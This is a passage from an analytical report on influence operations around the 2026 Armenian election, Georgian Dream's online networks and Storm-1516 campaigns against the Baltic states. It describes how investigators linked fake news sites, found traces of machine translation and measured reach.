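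Some of the accounts may be paid to post. On May 27 an X user posted a screenshot in which someone seems to offer a French user €100 to publish a Storm-1516 video about Pashinyan. The screenshot is unconfirmed, but other evidence also suggests payment. CNN reported that the owner of a pro-Trump account, @AlphaFox78, claimed to receive $100 a post from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin figure. Researchers at Clemson University found a group of marketing accounts, many with links to Nigeria or other African countries, that switched from advertising to politics before Hungary's 2026 election. At least seven of them also posted about Armenia. DFRLab has moderate confidence that some accounts were paid. Even if all 1,650 posts had cost €100 each, which nobody suggests, the year's total would have been only about €165,000.

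### Stories that began in Turkish newspapers

Established Turkish outlets with real audiences were the first to run more than half of the Storm-1516 stories that DFRLab analysed. Storm-1516's X accounts then cited "Turkish media reports" as if an independent source had confirmed the claims. For these stories, the operation did not need to invent a newspaper, which readers would have been unable to find if they looked it up.

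Okay Deprem, who describes himself as a journalist, is behind 40 percent of the operation's false claims about Pashinyan, according to IDMO's *How a Turkish propagandist is fueling a Russian disinformation campaign*. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, notes that most of the sites that publish Deprem are Turkish nationalist or pro-Russian. Deprem reported in the left-wing newspaper *Evrensel* that Pashinyan had agreed to let Turkey use part of the water of the Araks, a border river, for free. Armenpress' *Pashinyan’s spokesperson denies Turkish journalist’s Araks River report as disinformation* reports that the prime minister's spokesperson denied this and said Deprem had spread false stories before.

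Turkish outlets are a clever choice because news that Armenia is giving way may please nationalist readers in Turkey while alarming Armenians. The stories can also reach Armenian readers quickly. On October 14, 2025, the Turkish site Oda TV claimed that Pashinyan was ready to hand over Syunik, Armenia's southernmost province. *Spreading Turkish propaganda* (Manasyan, 2025) shows that within three days the story had appeared on the Azerbaijani site Haqqin and on AlphaNews, a pro-Russian outlet that publishes in Armenian. CGTN Turk, the Turkish service of China's state broadcaster, also published two Storm-1516 stories and soon removed them. Bodnar and N. say this was the first time the operation had used a Chinese state outlet.

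DFRLab did not establish that any of these outlets knew where the stories came from.

### Who was meant to read them

DFRLab measured the reach and language of fifteen of the campaigns in detail. Their 475 posts had 149.5 million views and 175,781 interactions, or about one interaction for every 850 views. The most viewed campaign, about handing over territory, had 24.13 million views but averaged only 434 interactions a post. A story that Pashinyan's wife was seeing a Muslim man had 7 million views and averaged 751 interactions. Verified accounts, whose posts X promotes, did not explain the views either. Their share fell from 59 percent in one campaign to 30 percent in a later one, while views rose from 12.87 million to 15.86 million.

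The posts were in eleven languages, but 91 percent were in English. Turkish came next with twelve posts, then French with eight. Only two of the fifteen campaigns had any content in Armenian. Of the 224 posts from accounts with a known country, 118 came from the United States, 20 from the United Kingdom and 4 from Russia. DFRLab concludes that the campaigns mainly aimed to shape how the outside world saw Armenia, and that their audience was mostly Western readers and the Armenian diaspora.

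Some diaspora groups passed the stories on. In April, GlobalHye, an Armenian group in the United States, reposted on Instagram a Storm-1516 video claiming that Pashinyan was selling Armenian public television to a Turkish company. In *Noise without effect*, a report for the research company CheckFirst, Marinier and Châtelet (2026) take this as proof that the operation reached the diaspora.

But the 91 percent figure describes posts on X, which few people in Armenia use. Facebook is the most popular network there, so a campaign aimed at Armenian voters would have to use it. Storm-1516 did so in the last weeks before the election. The Gnida Project found a Facebook profile called "Armenia Current Affairs" that bought advertisements linking to fake news sites in Armenian. One advertisement, for a fabricated video in which Pashinyan gropes the French president, Emmanuel Macron, drew close to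 500 comments. Another carried the false claim that the election commission had secret software, "Curtain", for changing the results. An X account spread a version of that story with the OSCE's election-monitoring logo on it, which made the claim appear to come from the election observers. Storm-1516 had worked the same way in Hungary two months earlier, using English sites and X accounts for foreign audiences and Facebook advertisements for Hungarians.

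The fairest reading is probably that there were two audiences, and that most of the countable activity aimed at the foreign one.

### How investigators connect websites

A single fake news site takes little effort to build, but dozens take a lot, so operators reuse servers, templates, images and code. DFRLab recorded these features for each site with a program called the Erebus OSINT Toolkit, and also looked at older copies of the pages in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. It put every domain, server address, certificate and author into one database and searched for values that two or more sites shared. It then weighed each match:

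| Weight | What the sites share | How much it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Tracking IDs, author accounts, email addresses, profile pictures tied to an email address | A lot, because someone had to own or choose them |
| Supporting | Server addresses, design themes, page structure, images | Something, because operators reuse them, but strangers can share them too |
| Context | Hosting company, popular plugins, common server software | Nothing alone, because countless unrelated sites have them in common |

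DFRLab groups sites only on strong and supporting signals. Context can back up a finding but never make one.

In August 2026, DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* examined a different set of sites, openly pro-Russian Armenian outlets, and found strong signals linking some of them. Five used the same Google advertising account, so one owner collected the revenue from all five. Nine had visitor counters from the Russian company Yandex with ID numbers within 182 of each other. Yandex issues these numbers in order to millions of sites, so someone must have registered the nine counters almost at once.

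Storm-1516 was more careful. No two of its sites that DFRLab tested shared a tracking ID, so the investigators had to rely on weaker evidence.

#### Page structure

DFRLab tested about a dozen sites that posed as Armenian, French, Canadian or British news outlets and found that ten were connected. The most closely linked pair was armeniadaily.am and dailyarmenia.am. Until 2019, one address had belonged to an Armenian news company and the other to a travel agency. New owners registered both in autumn 2025 through an intermediary that hid their names. They may have chosen old addresses because search engines tend to rank them above new ones. Both sites listed the same author.

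A web page is a tree of nested elements, such as a headline inside a column. Erebus compares two of these trees and scores their similarity from 0 to 100. Unrelated sites usually score below 50, while the strongest pairs scored between 80 and about 88. The two Armenian sites scored 86.2 against each other, and armeniadaily.am scored 88.3 against torontojournal.ca, a supposed Canadian newspaper.

This is suggestive, but the choice of comparison group makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Almost all the sites use Fox, a commercial design theme that anyone can buy, and DFRLab acknowledges that much of the similarity comes from shared themes, plugins and settings. DFRLab compared the sites with a set of Turkish news sites. Unrelated sites that also use Fox would be a better comparison, and they would presumably score well above 50. The shared theme is still stronger evidence than it would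 be alone, because it nearly always occurs alongside other links. It also matches the habits of CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that publishes material for Storm-1516 and is run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer.

#### Image names

The evidence for a second group is much better. DFRLab drew eighteen Armenian-language sites at random from a list that CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. The sites looked unrelated, with sixteen themes and three versions of the publishing software WordPress, but all eighteen gave their pictures short random names such as nTCCV1Y.jpg. Random names are common, but these used only some of the letters and digits, and used a few of them far more often than chance would produce. On every site at least 91 percent of the generated names fitted this restricted set of characters, and on most sites 97 percent or more did.

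DFRLab then looked for innocent explanations. None of the public naming tools it tried produced such names, and none of 43 other Armenian news sites, including big mainstream outlets and pro-Russian ones, used them. Those sites are a proper control group because they come from the same country and trade. The page-structure test lacked such a group. DFRLab concludes that one custom-built publishing tool probably fed all eighteen sites.

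At least 476 image files appeared on more than one of the sites, identical byte for byte but usually renamed each time. Two editors could download the same file from a news agency, so the matches prove little on their own, but they add to the other evidence that the sites were connected.

Then, on May 13, the operators changed how the sites named their files. Within 45 minutes, fifteen of the sites uploaded the same image, each under a random name of a new type, and after that day none of the eighteen used the old alphabet. Independent newsrooms are unlikely to all change how they name files on the same day. The image illustrated an article in which unnamed American journalists accused Pashinyan of "economic terrorism", and the article's web address had the same ending on every site. Marinier and Châtelet traced the article to the Foundation to Battle Injustice and found copies on 55 of the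 56 Armenian-language sites on their list within two days.

Smaller details also linked the sites. Six of them had moved to the same server between November 2025 and January 2026. Two listed the same three journalists, and DFRLab could not find real journalists with those names.

This evidence shows that one operator or group ran the eighteen sites, but DFRLab states that it doesn't identify who. The Storm-1516 label rests on other evidence, including the Foundation's article and leaked data from which CheckFirst had identified its first twelve domains. CheckFirst also found seventeen French-language sites that published material against France's left-wing parties around the March 2026 municipal elections. The French and Armenian networks shared four server addresses, so the operators seem to have set up both as one project.

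DFRLab ran the same tests on the Turkish outlets and found no meaningful links between them, which shows that the method does not find a hidden network in every group of outlets.

### Traces of AI in the Armenian text

DFRLab found Russian words in the middle of fluent Armenian sentences on three of the fake sites (armeniadaily.am, dailyarmenia.am and armenianinsider.am). The Russian verb for "stated" follows quotations in five articles, and the Russian word for "allegedly" appears in two. Other words combine the two languages. One joins the Russian word for "headquarters", in Cyrillic letters, to the Armenian ending that means "in", in Armenian letters. Another adds an Armenian adjective ending to the Russian stem for "forensic".

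Some words in the articles begin in one alphabet and end in another, with the correct grammar. A language model could easily produce such words because it builds text from fragments of words, while a human translator seems much less likely to, though a tired one might leave a whole Russian word in place. One article also contains stray English and Chinese, which a translator working from Russian would have no reason to add. DFRLab found nothing similar on the mainstream Armenian sites in its sample.

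Even so, DFRLab calls an automated Russian-to-Armenian pipeline "suspected rather than confirmed". Nobody has seen the program or its instructions, the mistakes don't reveal which tool made them, and they appear on only three sites. DFRLab's conclusion is firmer and treats the Russian words as confirmation that the operators probably relied on automated translation. On the three grades of evidence, the Russian words are a technical trace, and a better one than "Svetofor coalition".

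CheckFirst has stronger evidence from the Armenian-language sites. Marinier and Châtelet downloaded everything on the 56 sites and found a chatbot's replies in the published articles. Six sites carried the phrase "waiting for article text to rephrase and present as my own writing", which is what a model might answer if a script sent it instructions but no article. Another reply described the task as keeping all the names and leaving out any mention of sources. Nine sites published 109 copies of a refusal that read "the given text cannot be rewritten as it is not a journalistic ...". These phrases are close to proof that a language model rewrote at least some of the content, although they don't show whose model it was.

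They also show that people barely checked the results. Eight sites carried copies of a notice that some users could not open 168.am, a real Armenian news site, so a program was evidently collecting whatever real outlets published. One of the articles with a leftover reply accuses Strong Armenia, the party friendliest to Russia, of buying votes. Marinier and Châtelet treat the article as part of the campaign, but a program that rewrote the day's news regardless of its politics could just as well have produced it.

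Between November 1, 2025, and May 28, 2026, the network published 37,370 articles, and 94.9 percent of them were duplicates. That leaves about 1,900 different texts. As with EU Files in Moldova, the operators seem to have used AI mainly to make the sites look busy.

Other AI material attacked Pashinyan in sound and video:

- Operation Overload made roughly two dozen videos that put apparently AI-generated speech over real footage of celebrities. Nine of them, all urging Armenians not to let Pashinyan win, came out within two days in April.
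- The narration of Storm-1516's video about the Turkish base was AI-generated, according to fact-checkers at Factor TV whom JAMnews' *Fact-checkers debunk reports of Turkish military base deployment in Armenia as fake* quotes.
- On TikTok, CheckFirst searched for Pashinyan's name as a user in Paris would and mostly got hostile videos, many of them made with AI. Their makers included Armenians, members of the diaspora and an Azerbaijani who sells AI clips for special occasions. The AI videos did not necessarily get more views than the others.

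Armenians made AI fakes too. FIP.AM, an Armenian fact-checking site, describes local pages that regularly publish AI images and videos of Pashinyan speaking Turkish or tearing down the genocide memorial. The OSCE observers found that some candidates also spread manipulative AI content about their opponents. A fake about Pashinyan was therefore not necessarily Russian, even when its message suited Russia.

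### The result

Armenpress' *CEC announces final results of Armenia’s parliamentary elections* gives the shares of the vote, and Armenpress' *CEC announces seat allocation for new parliament* (2026) the seats:

| Party | Share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Contract (Pashinyan) | 49.75% | 64 |
| Strong Armenia | 23.27% | 29 |
| Armenia Alliance (led by former president Robert Kocharyan) | 9.92% | 12 |
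| Prosperous Armenia | 3.99% | 0 |

Turnout was 58.9 percent, or 1,476,769 voters. Prosperous Armenia missed the 4 percent threshold by roughly 160 votes. Civil Contract, which had held 69 of 107 seats in the old parliament, kept its majority. It did better than surveys had suggested, according to *Pashinian Declares Victory, Awaits Final Margin In Armenia's Crucial Parliamentary Vote*. But it fell short of the majority it needs to change the constitution, which will complicate peace with Azerbaijan, according to PISM's *Pashinyan's party wins parliamentary elections* (2026). Seven parties and alliances asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, and it refused on July 4.

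The OSCE observers said the vote offered a genuine choice and was well run. They also heard credible accounts of pressure on voters to attend rallies for the governing party, Civil Contract, and found that public television favoured the party and that the many criminal cases over vote-buying were mainly against the opposition.

### How much Armenian media took up

CheckFirst's *Noise without effect* (2026) concludes from Pashinyan's win that the operations had limited impact. That may be right, but the vote had many causes, and nobody knows what the result would have been without the campaigns. CheckFirst also did not measure what Armenian outlets published.

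In its August study, DFRLab and its partners compared nine mainstream Armenian news sites with nine pro-Russian ones over the five months before the election and the same months of 2025. They counted how often articles cited or linked to Russian outlets, and used a language model that compares meaning across languages to find text copied without credit.

The pro-Russian sites published about 16 percent more than a year earlier, and their citations of Russian outlets rose from roughly 64 to 78 per 1,000 articles. Over the same period, mainstream Armenian outlets' citations of Russian sources fell from 44 to 23 per 1,000 articles, although 47 percent of people in Armenia get news from Russian television. The mainstream outlets' citations of Western sources rose from 60 to about 160.

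DFRLab still found some 1,255 word-for-word matches between mainstream and pro-Russian sites in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. About 60 percent of the shared material was routine copy from Russian news agencies, but the rest had become more political. Material from state outlets such as Sputnik and RT grew from 13 to 24 percent of the total.

Pro-Russian activity on Telegram also had limited reach despite the effort behind it. Mentions of ten known pro-Russian channels in 100 popular Armenian news and politics channels rose by 46 percent, from 767 to 1,118, but most came from five channels that already leaned towards Russia. DFRLab also found 104 bots that left 13,226 comments. Almost all the comments were different, and they showed signs of AI writing. Each bot matched the language of the post, so the same account might write Armenian in one channel and Russian in another. The operation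 was more polished than the one in Moldova, but smaller. The bots wrote less than 2 percent of the comments, compared with 12.8 percent in Moldova, and over a third of the reactions to the bots' comments were negative.

The August study covers only direct citation and copying, so, as DFRLab notes, it cannot rule out that mainstream outlets spread Russia-friendly ideas of their own accord. It also misses some Storm-1516 stories, because the operation uses Turkish newspapers to hide the source. If an Armenian editor repeats a Deprem story and credits a Turkish newspaper, the study does not count a Russian citation. Ani Grigoryan, who heads CivilNet's fact-checking unit and co-wrote the website investigation, told the Taipei Times (2026) that Armenian outlets had picked up some of the false stories because they took the source for real media. The New Arab reported that after fact-checkers debunked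 one of these stories, about Pashinyan buying property with misappropriated French aid money, at least one local outlet took its article down and at least three left theirs up.

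## Georgia, where the ruling party spreads the same messages

Russian operations worked against the governments of Moldova and Armenia, but in Georgia, Russian networks spread the same message as the government, which tells voters that the West wants to drag them into a war.

Georgian Dream, the party founded by the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili, has governed since 2012. On October 26, 2024, it won a parliamentary election that international observers called "fundamentally flawed" (Buziashvili). A month later, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze made a statement that much of the public took as suspending Georgia's move towards the EU. *Anti-Western Rhetoric on Facebook* (Kobaladze and Dolidze, 2025) describes the protests that followed, which were still going on daily a year later. The main opposition parties boycotted the local elections of October 4, 2025, and Georgian Dream won 80.7 percent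 of the vote.

The party explains these events with a conspiracy theory. It claims that a hidden Western elite, the "global war party" or "deep state", starts wars around the world and wants Georgia to open a "second front" against Russia. According to the party, the West is preparing a "Tbilisi Maidan", a copy of Ukraine's 2013–14 uprising, because Georgian Dream refuses. Russia's SVR has also publicly accused the United States of planning a coup in Georgia.

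### Advertisements, groups and channels

The party spread much of this openly and without AI. A month before the 2024 vote, it hung street banners showing photographs of bombed Ukrainian cities beside peaceful Georgian ones and posted a video version on Facebook, as DFRLab's *Georgian Dream promotes images of bombed Ukrainian cities* (2024) documents. Pro-Russian Telegram channels in Moldova made the same threat of war that year, but in Georgia it came from the governing party.

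DFRLab also searched the Facebook advertisements of five pages affiliated with Georgian Dream for words such as "coup", "agents" and "revolution". It found 257 advertisements from June 1 to October 20, 2024, that alleged Western interference. They peaked on July 25 and September 15, after US congressional hearings critical of the party. The advertising continued after the election. In 2025, after Britain had sanctioned Georgian officials, the pro-government outlet POSTV paid Facebook to promote posts about child abuse in Britain.

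The party's opponents cannot match this spending. The International Society for Fair Elections and Democracy (ISFED), a Georgian election watchdog, calculated that Georgian Dream and affiliated actors accounted for over 80 percent of political and social advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Georgia between April and June 2026 (Kokaia, 2026, *Georgian Dream, public agencies spent over $280,000 on Meta ads*). The $280,000 is more than five times what Ilan Shor's network and its allies spent on Meta's platforms in three months before Moldova's 2025 election.

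Other tools were less open. A Facebook group called "Anti-Maidan" appeared in early October 2024. Its administrators included people from Georgian Dream, POSTV and the civil service. A Telegram channel that had published activists' private data during protests in 2023 renamed itself "Anti maidan!" and continued to target protesters.

### AI images of opponents

The record of AI use in Georgia is thin until late 2025. Buziashvili describes two images meant to discredit the protests. In one, which government-affiliated media shared, a gay couple kiss at a protest. It suited the party's claim that joining the EU would force Georgia to accept same-sex marriage. The other supposedly showed a detained protester who had thrown Molotov cocktails. Buziashvili calls the first image AI-generated and the second only apparently so. Both judgements rest on how the images look, which is the weakest grade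 of evidence. (A third picture, of an "armed protester", needed no AI. It was a real photograph of someone holding a camera tripod.)

Georgian fact-checkers usually look for visual errors, which count as technical traces, and then run the picture through several detectors. A typical example is *A Fake Facebook Account Shares AI-generated Photo of an Activist*, from Myth Detector, the country's best-known fact-checking site. It points out that the beard in the photo blends into the skin and that the earring and whistle are out of proportion, and it reports that three detectors gave the same result.

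CRRC-Georgia, a research institute in Tbilisi, has some figures on how common such images were. It analysed 4,017 posts from 16 Facebook pages and groups between November 29, 2024, and November 29, 2025. *Anti-Western Rhetoric and Visual Manipulation on Facebook* (Kobaladze, 2025) reports one AI case in the first months and eight in the last few. Cruder editing was far more common. On the Georgian-language pages, 21 percent of videos were manipulative, and many of these were real footage with added music, sound effects or film dialogue. The researchers chose most of the pages because they carried anti-Western content, so the figures don't describe Georgian Facebook as a whole.

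The AI clips mocked people more than they made factual claims. In one, former president Salome Zourabichvili, a critic of the government, feeds people who are supposed to be on hunger strike. Its label was in small English letters that many Georgian users could not read or would not notice. Both government and opposition supporters used AI. According to OC Media, ISFED's monitors found deepfakes of Zourabichvili and another opposition politician before the 2024 election, and a pro-opposition TikTok account with an AI image of the celebrations that would break out in Tbilisi if Georgian Dream lost.

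A harsher case began on November 21, 2026. A video showed a character resembling Tornike Razmadze, an activist and critic of the government, asking for work as a drug courier. Another post offered marijuana for sale and gave Razmadze's real phone number. The Messenger's *GYLA Calls for Investigation into AI Campaign Targeting Georgian Activist* (2026) reports that Myth Detector judged two of the videos to be AI-generated, again from visual errors and detectors. Razmadze blamed a Georgian Dream "troll department", but nobody has shown who made the videos. Kobakhidze said there should be an investigation if there were legal grounds.

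### AI pictures of supporters

In 2026, researchers found AI mostly in the profile pictures of fake accounts that like the government's posts. Myth Detector and ISFED reported the five networks below. Accent News' *Gvantsa from New York, Nana from Arizona, and other trolls* (2025) describes the oldest, and JAMnews covers three of the others in its April report, its August report and *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026).

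| When active | Fake accounts | What they boosted | Profile pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 32 | A quote from a riot police commander | Other people's photographs |
| April 2026 | 75 | Government messages on drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Some AI-generated |
| May 2026 | 1,551 | A television channel's tribute to Ivanishvili | Many stolen, some AI-generated |
| August 2026 | 230 | Kobakhidze's briefing on the "deep state" | Probably all AI-generated |
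| October 2026 | 445 | Posts by officials | AI-generated, some with six fingers |

On Independence Day in May, the pro-government channel Imedi TV posted a card that placed Ivanishvili beside the leaders of Georgia's independence movement. Most of the early reactions were laughing faces and sarcastic comments, but then the number of likes jumped. ISFED's *More Than 1500 Fake Facebook Accounts Supporting Bidzina Ivanishvili* (2026) traces the likes to fake accounts created in batches, 250 of them within five days in April 2024. By July 22, 1,343 of the accounts had disappeared from Facebook. ISFED does not know whether Meta or the operators removed them.

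Investigators can trace a stolen photograph to its owner, as when ISFED found that "Shalva Jugheli" had the face of a Turkish reporter. They can't do this with a generated face, which has no original, but other signs exposed the August network. Most of its profiles claimed to have moved to a Georgian city between July 20 and 24, 2026, and many of the pictures had the same composition, with Tbilisi in the background and a glass of wine or a cup of coffee in front. The detector Hive Moderation rated all 230 pictures more than 90 percent likely to be AI-generated. A popular photo filter might also raise these scores, so a comparison with real Georgian profiles would make them more convincing. Even without one, the scores, the malformed hands and the shared moving dates together make the finding hard to doubt.

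### What Meta removed

Georgian Dream had fake supporters online long before it could use AI to generate their faces. Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has removed networks aimed at Georgians several times. The counts below add up the accounts, pages and groups in Meta's statements, as reported by BM.ge, Rustavi 2, InterPressNews' *Facebook removed more than 100 fake accounts and pages* and Sakartvelos Ambebi. The Alt-Info figure is from DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets connected to Georgian far-right group Alt-Info* (2020).

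| Announced | Whom Meta linked the network to | Items removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Panda, a Georgian advertising agency, and the Georgian Dream-led government | 418 |
| Spring 2020 | Espersona, a Georgian media firm | 790 |
| Spring 2020 | People associated with the United National Movement, an opposition party | 153 |
| October 2020 | Alt-Info, a Georgian far-right group | 130 |
| Early 2023 | The government's Strategic Communications Department | 117 |
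| August 2024 | People associated with IMA Digital, a marketing firm registered in Moscow | 117 |

DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook network shut down in Georgia* (2020) reports that Espersona's owner had ties to Georgian Dream. If Espersona's network is included, the party, its government and firms close to the party account for 1,325 of the items, and the Moscow firm accounts for 117. The comparison covers only what Meta caught and announced for Georgia. It leaves out a network linked to the openly pro-Russian Alliance of Patriots, which Facebook removed before the October 2020 election, and Russian networks that reached Georgians among other audiences.

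The 2023 case is the most awkward for the government, because the Strategic Communications Department is supposed to fight disinformation. Its network attacked the opposition during that year's protests against the foreign agents law, and sometimes posted in the middle of the night to keep up with events. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook network linked to Georgian government StratCom unit* (2023) suggests that the people who ran it also managed five websites and a Telegram channel. ISFED had named the department's employees as the likely managers two years earlier.

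The domestic networks also had more followers than the Moscow network. About 442,000 accounts followed the pages that Facebook removed in 2019, whose operators had spent under $316,000 on advertising. According to The Messenger, the Moscow network spent about $77,000 and had roughly 3,800 followers on Facebook. The network criticised the protesters of 2024 and supported Georgian Dream. ISFED's *Advertised Campaign led by Russia Against Pro-European Protest* describes how it returned after Meta's removals with new pages that did the same.

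### The Russian networks alongside

Other Russian operations were active around the 2024 election. The Pravda network opened two sites aimed at Georgia and published more than a thousand articles on them. NewsFront, a platform tied to Russian intelligence services, used a Georgian-language Telegram channel to warn of a Western "coup".

In June 2024, X accounts belonging to Doppelgänger, the operation that copies newspaper websites, targeted American users with posts that discredited Georgia's protests against the foreign agents law. They promoted interviews with members of Russia-linked Georgian parties, and their main claim was that the US secretly organises the protests. Georgian Dream officials were telling Georgians the same thing. DFRLab's *Suspicious websites amplify narratives from sanctioned Russian entities targeting Georgia* (2025) found a similar pattern a year later, when several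 foreign-language sites claimed that the West had attempted a coup before the local elections. One of them, the English-language Intel Drop, published 21 articles on Georgia between January and October 2025.

### Georgian Dream's own charge of interference

Before the 2024 vote, Georgian officials argued that Russia lacked the capacity to interfere and that the West was interfering instead. In October 2023, the State Security Service had already accused USAID, the American aid agency, of funding groups to stir up unrest, according to DFRLab's *Georgia’s ruling party using Facebook ads to claim Western interference* (2024). On December 5, 2026, Geotimes quoted Davit Matikashvili, a member of parliament for the ruling party, as saying that USAID had built a network of agents in Georgia and paid media and social media to sway opinion.

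Part of the charge is true. Western governments do fund Georgian civil society, and some of that money goes to election monitoring. But the British embassy, for example, announced its election grants, so they were not covert. The party can also point to October 4, 2025, when some demonstrators tried to storm the presidential residence. That is evidence of a violent attempt by Georgians, not of foreign direction. The party has used the charge to justify the foreign agents law, which also burdens the country's fact-checkers.

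### Why foreign and domestic operators are hard to tell apart

In Moldova and Armenia, the content of a fake gave some hint of its origin, because the government was unlikely to be behind attacks on itself. It gives no such hint in Georgia, where an anonymous post about a Western coup could have come from the SVR, the ruling party, a page administrator who admires Ivanishvili or a firm in Moscow.

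Tracing a story to its first appearance doesn't settle the question either, because Russian and Georgian sources borrow from each other. In June 2025, two Russian intelligence services accused Britain of leading a campaign to destabilise Georgia, and Georgian Dream officials repeated the accusation within days. That September, the Russian outlet Rhythm of Eurasia described ordinary training for Georgian activists as British preparation for a revolution, a version that pro-government Georgian media had already published.

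Both sides also attack the same people at the same time. Pro-government and pro-Kremlin actors both took part in a campaign against demonstrators during the protests of March 2023, in which Myth Detector (2023) counted 33 Facebook pages and 27 fake accounts. They may have coordinated, but a shared enemy would produce the same pattern.

Western governments have sanctioned several Georgian officials, some of them over alleged work for Russian intelligence, so direct ties are possible. But Georgian Dream's interests conflict with Russia's on territory. The party promised to win back Abkhazia and South Ossetia through patient talks with Moscow, and Ivanishvili suggested that Georgians should apologise for the 2008 war. Russia reaffirmed that it recognises the two regions as independent, reopened Abkhazia's main airport and made it easier for residents to become Russian citizens. A party that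 simply took orders from Moscow would probably not have campaigned on a promise that Russia was publicly contradicting, so overlapping interests seem the better explanation for most of the shared messaging.

Login and payment records can help show who runs fake accounts, and Meta can see both. Outside researchers only have public data, so it is clear who benefits from the fake accounts of 2026, but not confirmed who runs them. ISFED found that many of its 1,551 accounts followed pages close to Georgian Dream, which suggests a domestic network. But some also posted fake reviews for companies, so the operator may sell likes to anyone who pays.

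Two other cases from 2026 are even less clear. In April, someone opened accounts in the names of a former American ambassador and the current British one, both with a link to a Russian-language Telegram channel, according to JAMnews. The link could be a trace of the operator or just an advertisement. In August, the State Security Service opened a sabotage investigation into fake accounts on X, which had claimed that Georgians abandoned Russian tourists in a forest and contaminated their food. The Messenger's *Georgia Opens Sabotage Probe Into 'Anti-Russian Tourism' Disinformation Campaign* (2026) quotes an official of the service as saying that the campaign was "controlled" "from a foreign country", which the official did not name.

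## Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2026

The three Baltic states joined NATO and the EU in 2004, so a single election there is unlikely to decide whether they side with Russia or the West, as one might in Moldova. Russia can still try to make membership less valuable. Under NATO's Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each government then takes "such action as it deems necessary". In a crisis, Baltic security would depend on decisions in Berlin, Warsaw and Washington. Russia could therefore gain as much from convincing German voters that Latvia is reckless or badly run as from convincing Latvians.

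The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Information War in the Baltic States* (2026) describes the three countries as testing grounds for information warfare and calls alliance unity the basis of NATO's deterrence. Khar Center adds more local reasons for targeting them. Estonia and Latvia have Russian minorities, all three countries are among Ukraine's strongest supporters, and only Poland has taken in more Ukrainian refugees relative to its population.

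### The airspace story

The year's longest-running false story was that the Baltic states had opened their airspace so that Ukraine could attack Russia. Pro-Russian sources made the claim after stray Ukrainian drones, apparently heading for targets in Russia, crashed in Latvia and Estonia on March 25. Two days after the crashes, the Latvian Ministry of Defence (2026) called the claims a large-scale, coordinated information operation against all three countries. BECID (2026), a Baltic centre that studies disinformation, says the story succeeded partly because it shaped people's first impression before verified information could spread.

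More drones came down in Latvia on May 7, and an oil tank at a storage site in Rēzekne, in the east of the country, was damaged. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister lost their posts over the incident, according to Truth Africa's *A Baltic hoax with an African address*. No fake news site discussed so far has affected a government as much as this real drone incident did.

Re:Baltica (2026), a Latvian investigative newsroom, traced the spread of a statement by Russia's SVR that Latvian officials denied. Russian television personalities and war channels repeated it first. Telegram channels aimed at Baltic audiences then picked it up, including Baltnews, Sputnik Lithuania, Sprats in Exile and Shadows of the Baltics. Some of these channels have links to former RT contributors who once lived in the region and to local activists who fled to Russia. The channels mixed the statement with reports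 of drones, power cuts and troop movements, and with the claim that NATO would not protect Latvia. Some presented the official denials as proof that the SVR had "struck a nerve".

In Moldova, fake news portals had passed off an SVR press release as local news. The Baltic channels did much the same thing using people who know the region, which doesn't require AI.

DFRLab's *Russian narratives about Baltic drone incursions miss Europe, land in Global South* (2026) found that the story did not reach mainstream audiences in NATO countries and did best in Latin America and Africa. If the aim was to make allies doubt the Baltic states, the story failed. Russia may also have wanted to look like the injured party elsewhere, and French-speaking Africa was a sensible place to retell the story for that purpose.

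In late November, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported a much larger reach for the campaign accusing the Baltic states, about 2.58 billion "contacts", equal to almost a third of humanity. Figures like this usually add up the entire audience of every outlet that carried a story and count the same person again for each outlet, so they are a poor measure of how many people read it. 15min's *„Debunk.org“: Kremliaus propagandos arsenale* reported that month that Russian officials and Kremlin-friendly media had been escalating the accusation all year.

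### Storm-1516 in August

DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four false stories that ran between July 30 and August 17. X accounts previously linked to Storm-1516 started or helped spread them. @ROYALMRBADNEWS and @camaradamachado made some of the earliest posts. Two of the stories used clones of reputable media outlets, which DFRLab considers typical of Storm-1516, an operation others have publicly attributed to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The cloning alone would be weak evidence, because anyone can copy a logo, but the accounts' earlier posts for Storm-1516 strengthen the connection. DFRLab concludes that the campaign aimed to weaken international trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine.

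A fake Euronews report from August 14 fits this pattern closely in its date, its borrowed logo and the kind of accounts that spread it. In the clip, a Ukrainian soldier shoots three NATO soldiers during the exercise Baltic Trust 26 and then kills himself. Baltic Trust 26 was a real exercise in Latvia, where about 650 people from Latvia, other NATO states and partners including Ukraine, Australia and Japan practised defence against drones at the Sēlija training area from August 3 to 14. The video appeared on the last day, which helped to suggest that the supposed deaths had disrupted the exercise.

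The Latvian armed forces denied the story the same day in the Ministry of Defence's *Tiek izplatīta dezinformācija par militārajām mācībām "Baltic Trust 26"*. Their analysts noted that some of the X accounts spreading it had verification badges and many followers, but that few real users responded to their posts. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, reports that Ukraine's embassy also denied it. The story still kept spreading until September 6. Euronews (2026) published its own check on September 7, more than three weeks after the first posts. Less than an hour later, Vakarų ekspresas debunked the story for Lithuanian readers in *Sufabrikuotame „Euronews“ vaizdo įraše išgalvotas mirtinas Ukrainos kario šūvis NATO pratybose* (2026).

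The view counts show where the audience was:

| Version on X | Views | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A German-language post of August 14 | 1.2 million | Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site |
| An English-language version | 182,000 | Polskie Radio |
| A Polish post that put Polish soldiers among the dead | 52,000 | Polskie Radio |

The German figure comes from Faktenfackel's *Gefälschtes Euronews-Video*, which summarises Mimikama's check, and the other two come from Polskie Radio. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania and Poland borders the country, so both publics have a stake in whether Baltic exercises are safe. The Polish version claimed that Polish soldiers had died. Polskie Radio reports that the clip also circulated on Telegram in Ukraine, where it could make people wonder why their soldiers were training abroad.

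The low engagement that the Latvian analysts noticed is a reason to think that part of the German number is inflated.

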